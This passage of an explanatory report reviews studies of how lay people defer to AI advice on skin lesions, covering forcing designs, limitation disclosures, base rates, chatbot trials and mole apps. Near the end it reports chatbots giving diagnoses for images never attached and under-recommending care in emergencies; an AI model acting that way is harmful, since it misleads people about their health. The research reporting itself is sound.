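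Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion made no detectable difference to lay people's final accuracy, which was 0.5 percentage points higher in the Human-First groups (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher). This is compatible with the difference in deference. If 42% of people are deferential in one order and 50% in the other, the more deferential group makes roughly one extra mistake for every eight people, which lowers its overall accuracy by only about 1 point. In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues write that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. They do not report the same comparison for correct suggestions, so it is unclear whether answering first also made people less willing to accept those.

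The AI-First groups made their second decision with the AI's advice hidden, which also tested a different remedy. Their accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so asking people to look again without the advice did little to undo its influence. Participants who were not deferential improved by about 1 point, but this is partly circular, because anyone who corrected one of the AI's mistakes on the second look was counted as non-deferential for doing so.

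### Making people think before they accept an answer

Designers call features like these *cognitive forcing functions*. They interrupt quick decisions to make people think, as hospital checklists do. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.

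A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to revise. Two other designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Each participant used two designs, one of which sometimes had no AI.

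The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for right advice follow from the other two columns:

| Design | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% with the immediate ones (p = 0.003). Forcing prevented almost half of the loss from wrong advice, but people were still much less accurate than those who had no AI. It also appears to have removed about a sixth of the gain from right advice. The share of the loss prevented was therefore about three times the share of the gain lost, close to the ratio of 3.1 needed to break even in the mole experiment. If lay people judging moles reacted the same way, they would make fewer mistakes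 when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy would hardly change.

The experiment does not show which forcing design worked, because the researchers pooled all three for the main comparison and found no significant differences between them. Ventura and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence for making people commit to an answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites it as evidence for making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, which none of the three designs did.

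People found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate ones. Across designs, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its display based on customer satisfaction could therefore choose one that encourages deference.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. With forcing, the share of people who found the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among those who scored high and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. On the easier task of picking the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount.

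### Thinking harder helps only if people can check the answer

The meal task gave people a good chance of catching the AI's mistakes. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, and the AI was wrong when it failed to recognise that ingredient. A person who saw, for example, rice on the plate could correct it. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

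Moles are different because making lay people think for longer may not help if they don't know what distinguishes an atypical mole from a melanoma. By the earlier estimate, lay people working alone correctly classified about 52% of the lesions the AI got wrong, when guessing would have given 50%. They might reject more wrong labels because they trust their own guesses more, but then they would reject more right labels too.

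Later experiments suggest that forcing does not always work. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

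*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments on tasks where checking is fairly easy. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. They saw a suggested answer with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Someone who can see every step of a path can check it by adding up the distances, but there is no similar calculation for checking how a mole has been classified.

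### Telling people about the AI's limits

Another approach is to warn people in advance about what the AI does badly. Ventura and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 418 people in the United Kingdom. After a lesson on the ABCDE rule, each participant examined 15 skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap with an expert's outline of the lesion. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

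The researchers randomly assigned participants to five introductions. The last column gives the average of the trust and trustworthiness ratings, as estimated by the researchers' model:

| Introduction | What participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
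| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71.2 |
| Limitations | Full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction | 73.1 |

People who learned about the system's limitations trusted its predictions about 6 points more than those who received little information (p = 0.027 after adjusting for their backgrounds). They also rated the predictions as more accurate. A warning may make a system seem honest, or a fuller introduction may make it more familiar. Designers cannot assume that disclosing a weakness will make users more cautious.

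The comparison also doesn't isolate the warning, because the limitations group saw example predictions that the low-information group did not. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison, since its introduction differed only in the demonstration. Its average rating was only 1.9 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.421).

The researchers mainly studied *calibration*, which they measured as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks of performance, including the AI's accuracy on the cases that the person saw. Calibration in the limitations group differed significantly from that in the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, they found no such difference on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI. They conclude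 that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual cases.

People can be well calibrated in this sense without being able to recognise mistakes. If the AI is right on 70% of the lesions and a person rates every prediction 70, the person's average rating matches the AI's accuracy, but the ratings are the same for right and wrong predictions. Participants also did not diagnose any lesions, so the study cannot show whether any introduction made them less likely to follow a wrong label.

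Participants did not steadily improve with experience over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was not significant once the model included the type of introduction. The researchers could not fit a model of how calibration changed over time, so this result is only about the level of trust. Participants also never found out which predictions were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

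The set of 15 cases that a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings were calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The researchers suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But part of the effect comes from how calibration is measured. If the AI is right on 70% of one set and 90% of another, someone who rates their trust at 70 for every case will be perfectly calibrated on the first set and off by 20 points on the second. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

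### Letting people test the prediction

The display in that study came from a web program that Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues (2025), in *SkinSplain*, built for research on trust. A user picks a lesion from a public collection, since the program doesn't accept personal photographs, and can rotate, blur, brighten or darken it. The program then shows these aids:

- **Melanoma score.** This runs from 0 for a confident benign prediction to 10 for a confident malignant one.
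- **Reliability score.** At each layer of the network, the program finds the training images that the network treats as closest to the new one. The score is higher when the network handles the new image consistently from layer to layer.
- **Heatmap.** This marks the pixels that most influenced the prediction.
- **Similar images.** The program can also show the closest melanoma and the closest benign lesion.

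The sliders could help lay people notice wrong labels without medical knowledge. If a mole changes from "nevus" to "melanoma" when the user rotates the photograph, at least one of the labels must be wrong. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, similar contradictions in chatbot explanations made people less willing to rely on wrong answers. But correct labels can also change and wrong ones can stay the same, so the benefit depends on how much more often wrong labels change.

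Ventura and colleagues used fixed pictures without the sliders or similar images, so their results don't show whether these features help. Their limitations group saw that small changes to a photograph could affect predictions in general, but could not try this on the lesion they were judging.

### Text that expresses doubt

A language model could also express doubt about a particular label. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell the user, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In the mole experiment, GPT-4V's instructions did not allow it to express such doubt.

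Expressing doubt about a label helps only if it happens more often with wrong labels than with right ones. Suppose a warning halves people's willingness to follow a label and appears on 60% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. With the average effects from the mole experiment, the loss from wrong advice would fall from 17.0 points to about 12, and the gain from right advice would fall from 10.6 to 9.5. Overall accuracy would stay almost the same, because the warning is three times as common on wrong labels as on right ones. If it were equally common on both, overall accuracy would fall.

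The effect of doubt on safety also depends on the label. Someone with a melanoma may not see a doctor if they doubt the label "melanoma", whereas doubting "nevus" may lead to an unnecessary appointment. A program for the public might therefore need to show doubt more readily when it labels a mole harmless than when it labels one dangerous.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple form of case-by-case doubt by adding a confidence score to the explanation. Adding the score made no significant difference on any measure. This is not strong evidence against more explicit warnings, because a percentage is easier to overlook than a sentence advising the user not to rely on the answer. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, cautious text still misled people more than heatmaps did, but the experiment did not test a confident version of the text, so the caution may have helped somewhat.

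The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends trials that compare an AI prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. A similar trial on classifying moles would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the statement of uncertainty.

### Showing evidence for both diagnoses

A more ambitious design also presents the evidence against the AI's label. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing designs still explain only the machine's decision, and proposes building decision support around hypotheses instead. For a mole, the program could ask for the user's first impression and then list the visible signs that fit a melanoma and those that fit a nevus.

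For a dysplastic nevus, the text could point out that an uneven border is common in both melanomas and atypical moles. Readers need this comparison to judge the sign, and a simple list of points for and against the label might not provide it. If the language model can find two signs for and two against in almost any photograph, the list will make readers less certain of correct labels as well as wrong ones.

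The closest evidence on two-sided text comes from doctors and is discouraging. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong first suggestions most often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, though those cases may have been harder. The list did not argue against the first choice, so the experiment did not directly test two-sided text.

An AI can also show similar cases from both diagnoses. The program by Katzke and colleagues shows the most similar melanoma and the most similar benign lesion, to draw attention to how lesions that look alike can have very different implications. They did not test how this affects users' decisions. Because the program always shows one of each, the diagnoses alone cannot indicate that the AI is wrong, as the mix of labels could in the experiment by Gassner and colleagues.

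### What Xu and colleagues recommend

Xu and colleagues make several recommendations for designers, but their experiment tested only some of them:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask for the user's answer first | Xu and colleagues found fewer deferential lay participants and no difference in final accuracy |
| Show uncertainty for each case | Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable benefit from adding a confidence score to an explanation |
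| Prefer similar cases to a written explanation | Xu and colleagues found a smaller loss from wrong advice with similar cases, but the difference could be due to chance |
| Present the label as preliminary information that a professional should check | Xu and colleagues did not test this |
| Adapt the display to people who defer a lot | Xu and colleagues did not test this |
| Seek a second human opinion when the AI greatly changes the user's assessment | Xu and colleagues did not test this |

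They recommend the first item mainly for clinicians, although the lay results support it better. Zewe describes a variation in which the user gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This makes sense for a rash with dozens of possible causes. If the only options are melanoma and nevus, the AI would always have to suggest the one the user didn't choose, even when the user was right.

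To adapt the display, the program must identify deferential users. It can't identify them by their mistakes because it can't detect which of its labels are wrong. It could record how often people change their answers to match its label, but someone who changes many answers may simply have started with many wrong ones.

If every change of answer triggered a second opinion, lay people in the Human-First group would need roughly one or two consultations each over 12 photographs. On average, they changed about 1.4 answers to match the AI, and about a quarter of those changes were from right to wrong. A reliable second opinion on each change would catch those errors.

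Asking people to answer first, or checking every change of mind, would not catch mistakes that the user and the AI shared from the start, because the AI's label only confirms what the person already believed. If lay people initially got about 52% of the photographs the AI misclassified right, they got the other 48% wrong before seeing any advice. Wrong advice added 17 points, bringing their error rate to about 65%. About three-quarters of their wrong final answers on those photographs were therefore ones they had given before seeing the advice.

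## Do the results hold for people using AI on their own skin?

The lay participants in the mole experiment judged other people's skin, so missing a melanoma did not endanger their own health. Many people now ask AI about their own bodies. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

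Some of these people never see a doctor about the problem. In a March poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year said they later saw a doctor or other health professional. The other 42% include people who didn't need to. But in a British survey reported by Pharmacy Business, 15% had asked a chatbot about a health problem instead of making an appointment with their family doctor. Both surveys covered health questions in general, not only moles.

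### A stranger's mole and one's own

People checking their own skin have to decide whether to show a mole to a doctor, which can make sense even if the mole is probably harmless. Xu and colleagues instead asked participants to choose between "melanoma" and "nevus", and they acknowledge that this choice may not reflect how lay people judge whether a lesion needs medical attention.

This difference can make deference look more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a wrong "nevus" label lowers someone's estimate of the chance of melanoma from 60% to 40%. In the experiment their answer changes from right to wrong, but at home they would probably still see a doctor. If the label lowers the estimate from 30% to 2%, they answer "nevus" before and after seeing it, so the experiment records no effect, but at home they might cancel an appointment.

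People at home may also know how the mole has changed, feel that it has become raised, or notice that it looks unlike their other moles. The participants had no such grounds for rejecting a wrong label, so deference could be lower at home. Fear could lower or raise deference, since a worried person may check the AI's reasons more carefully or may stop looking as soon as the program labels the mole harmless.

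Other differences probably make wrong advice more common at home, or harder to reject. Xu and colleagues used only sharp photographs, and a classifier is likely to make more mistakes on blurred or badly lit ones. Their participants had just learned the ABCDE rule, which someone at home may not know. Someone who uploads a photograph also usually sees the AI's answer before committing to their own, as in the AI-First groups, where somewhat more people were deferential.

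The participants were 33 on average, so they were fairly similar in age to the people who use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of American adults under 30 do so, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over. The experiment provides little evidence about older people, who are more likely to get melanoma.

### What changes when melanoma is rare

Half the moles in the experiment were melanomas. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 of the lesions people photograph is a melanoma, and that a classifier correctly labels 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless lesions, roughly as the one in the experiment did. Out of 10,000 lesions, it would correctly label 85 of the 100 melanomas, but it would also label 1,485 of the 9,900 harmless lesions "melanoma". Only 85 of its 1,570 melanoma labels, or about 5%, would be right.

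In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *m* the share of lesions that are melanomas, the share of "melanoma" labels that are right is

*sm* / (*sm* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *m*)).

The same classifier gives very different results as melanoma becomes rarer:

| Melanomas among the lesions | "Melanoma" labels that are right | "Nevus" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 85% | 15%, or about 1 in 7 |
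| 1 in 10 | 39% | 1 in 52 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.4% | 1 in 562 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 1 in 5,662 |

The figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption. Specialists estimate that fewer than 1 in 10,000 moles become cancerous, according to The National's *Patients warned off using AI chatbots for self-diagnosis as flaws revealed* (2026). But people tend to photograph the moles that worry them, so cancer should be more common among photographed moles.

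The assumed sensitivity may be too high. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a review that pools earlier studies, reports a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 86% for AI. With those values, about 5% of melanoma labels would still be right, but the classifier would miss 24 of the 100 melanomas instead of 15. The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 43% to 93%).

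The rarity of melanoma also changes which mistakes people see. In the example, 1,485 of the classifier's 1,500 mistakes are false alarms. The same classifier would make equal numbers of false alarms and misses if half the lesions were melanomas. The average loss of 17 points from wrong advice therefore reflects a different mix of mistakes from the one people would usually see at home. If people are more or less likely to resist an alarming label than a reassuring one, the loss at home could be quite different.

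Someone who believed every label would mostly suffer needless worry. Acting on a melanoma label can still be sensible, because a mole with that label has about a 1 in 18 chance of being melanoma, up from 1 in 100, and many people would want a doctor to check it. The appointment also corrects the mistake if the label is wrong, though this can take extra work. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to change their minds as well as find the right one. A person who believes a wrong "nevus" label may never see a doctor who could correct it.

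That label is most dangerous when the person already has a reason for concern. According to Caraviello and colleagues, 84% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions change over time, so a change multiplies the odds of melanoma by 8.4. For an average photographed mole with a 1% chance of being a melanoma, that would raise the chance to about 8%. If a classifier that sees only the photograph then labels the mole a nevus, the chance falls to about 1.5%, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent. That is still higher than the original 1%, so someone who let the label outweigh the change they had noticed would be reassured too easily.

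### Lay people with a list of possible conditions

A larger experiment comes closer to the way people look up skin problems. In *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, Sayres and Liu (2026) describe a randomised study that they and their colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* as *Consumer Understanding of Skin Concerns With an AI-Powered Informational Tool*. The 2,345 American participants, who had all looked for information about a skin concern in the past year, saw photographs and medical histories of real patients and imagined that the problem was their own. The 127 cases came from an online dermatology service, according to *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026).

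One group used web searches or whatever else they normally would. A second used a prototype from Google that listed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. The third used the same interface, but a panel of dermatologists had supplied the conditions. The researchers call this the "Wizard of Oz" group, because it imitates an AI that always agrees with the experts. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) gives the exact results, and the last column follows from the other two:

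| Source of help | Named a condition | Named a correct condition | Correct among those who named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and other usual tools | 41.2% | 7.9% | 19% |
| AI prototype | 62.3% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Dermatologists' diagnoses | 61.8% | 36.2% | 59% |

The AI nearly tripled the share of correct answers, partly because more people were willing to answer. Among those who named a condition, accuracy roughly doubled. People's answers depended on the list, since they did better with the same interface when dermatologists filled it in. Even with the dermatologists' list, those who named a condition were wrong about 41% of the time. A list of several conditions gives people no single label to defer to, and they evidently found it hard to choose.

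Knowing the name of a condition did little to help people decide what to do. They chose an appropriate next step 60% of the time with their usual tools and about 63% with the dermatologists' diagnoses, a small but significant improvement. The AI prototype did not significantly improve their choices. Its users were also slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30%, against 27% in the web search group).

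Sayres and Liu think the information may have been too general, because it described each condition but not the severity of the case in the photograph. In HCPLive's *Patient Awareness of Dermatologic Conditions Using AI* (2026), Sayres suggests that future tools may need clearer recommendations or cues about urgency. The name and the next step are more closely linked for moles, since "melanoma" means seeing a doctor. People who defer to a mole classifier may therefore be more likely to act on its mistakes than people who pick a rash from a list.

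Sayres and Liu also describe a smaller study in which 110 people in California used an app on their own skin. They relied heavily on matching their skin to the textbook pictures. More of them could name their condition afterwards, though most still could not. Clinicians judged the app's suggestions consistent with their own assessments 86% of the time. Every participant saw a clinician straight after using the app, so the study cannot show whether a wrong suggestion would have stopped anyone from seeking care.

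### Chatbots that both diagnose and explain

In the mole experiment, GPT-4V had to defend a label that a separate classifier had chosen. Someone who uploads a photograph to a chatbot today gets the diagnosis and the reasons from one model, can ask further questions, and is using a far more capable model than GPT-4V. Each change could lower or raise deference to wrong answers:

| Change | How it could lower deference | How it could raise deference |
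|---|---|---|
| One model diagnoses and explains | The text can mention doubts, contrary signs and other diagnoses | The text can still argue only for the model's first answer |
| Users can ask questions | They can add the mole's history and may notice contradictions | A leading question may produce the answer they hope for |
| The model is more capable | Better explanations may make the remaining doubts clearer | Mistakes are rarer, so users have less reason to check |

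The best evidence about conversations with AI comes from a trial outside dermatology. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. They asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources.

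When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were significantly worse at naming conditions than people using their usual sources, and no better at choosing what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

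In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their final answer. So they did not simply defer to the AI, but they weren't very selective either, since 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that people finally listed.

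Some people reacted to the tone of the replies, and one explained their choice with "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some details and later used them to test the model's suggestions. A person with a mole could do the same by first asking about the photograph and then mentioning that the mole had grown. If the answer didn't change, they would have a reason to distrust it.

A photograph solves part of the communication problem because the person doesn't have to describe the mole, but they still have to mention its history. The three models in the trial are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at prompting people for that history, so the trial is a poor guide to how accurate people would be with a chatbot in late 2026. It is still good evidence that the score a model gets when tested alone does not carry over to the people who use it.

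Current models' accuracy also varies widely between skin conditions. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, ChatGPT-5 recognised psoriasis correctly in 93.1% of cases. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, four chatbots together correctly diagnosed only 25.0% of nail disorders, compared with 70.6% for dermatologists. In Magnus Lynch's test, models newer than these correctly diagnosed about 42% of lesions that doctors had thought worth a biopsy. Someone who has received good advice about a rash could easily trust the same chatbot too much when asking about a mole.

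The National reports an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which Siddharth Vohra asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude about medical images that he had deliberately not attached. The models gave a diagnosis in 18% of 11,700 replies. When the question was about a mole and the patient was a 65-year-old white man, Claude nearly always diagnosed melanoma. Age and skin colour do affect the risk, and participants in the mole experiment could see the patient's skin colour but did not know the patient's age. But a diagnosis based only on such facts contains no information about the man's own mole, and if his upload had failed, he could mistake it for a reading of his photograph.

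AI advice on whether to seek care has had mixed results in tests. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to care at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the tests. Across the studies reviewed in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), language models chose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time and lay people 47% to 62%. On those figures, a lay person would often do better by following the model, as in the mole experiment.

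### Apps that check moles

Dedicated skin cancer apps are more like the tested system, because they usually classify a single photograph, but many are much less accurate. IBTimes Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* describes a study of 10 apps that was published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. The researchers uploaded photographs of 110 benign lesions and 83 cancerous or precancerous ones, including 20 melanomas. They wanted each app to flag at least 90% of the dangerous lesions and clear at least 80% of the benign ones.

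No app met both the sensitivity and specificity targets. Two met the sensitivity target, but only by flagging nearly every photograph, and one met the specificity target. Sensitivity ranged from about 42% to 96% and specificity from 0% to 80%. One app missed all 20 melanomas. Trained staff took the photographs, so results at home could be worse.

In the mole experiment, advice improved people's overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. An app that flagged every photograph in the *Annals* study would have been right on 83 of 193, or 43%. Deferring to an app like that would make people less accurate, and a persuasive explanation would lower their accuracy further.

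App makers may also describe the same product differently in different places. HotNews.ro's *Modul în care chatboții și aplicațiile AI sunt folosite*, based on reporting by Reuters, gives the example of Eureka Health. The developer stated on the product's Apple app store page that the app did not diagnose disease, but invited people on its own website to become their own doctor. Apple removed the app after Reuters asked about it.

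### Fewer disclaimers

Chatbots' answers now rarely include a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to models released between 2023 and 2025. With each skin image they asked, "What does this image of my skin mean?" They report that 19.6% of answers from the 2023 models included a disclaimer, compared with 1.05% from the 2025 models.

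The second figure looks too low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.0% of skin images and 68.8% of chest X-rays. A simple average over the four models and three kinds of image is about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published figure. The decline is clearer within individual companies. For skin images, OpenAI's rate fell from 11.8% with GPT-4 Turbo to zero with GPT-4.5, and xAI's fell from 3.3% to zero.

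Sharma and colleagues did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. Ventura and colleagues found that people who learned about an AI's limitations trusted its predictions slightly more than those who received little information, so a disclaimer might not make anyone more careful. A disclaimer also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, not suggestions to consult a doctor. Those suggestions may be more useful than a disclaimer, because a person who accepts a wrong "nevus" label can still get the right diagnosis if they follow the advice to have the mole examined.
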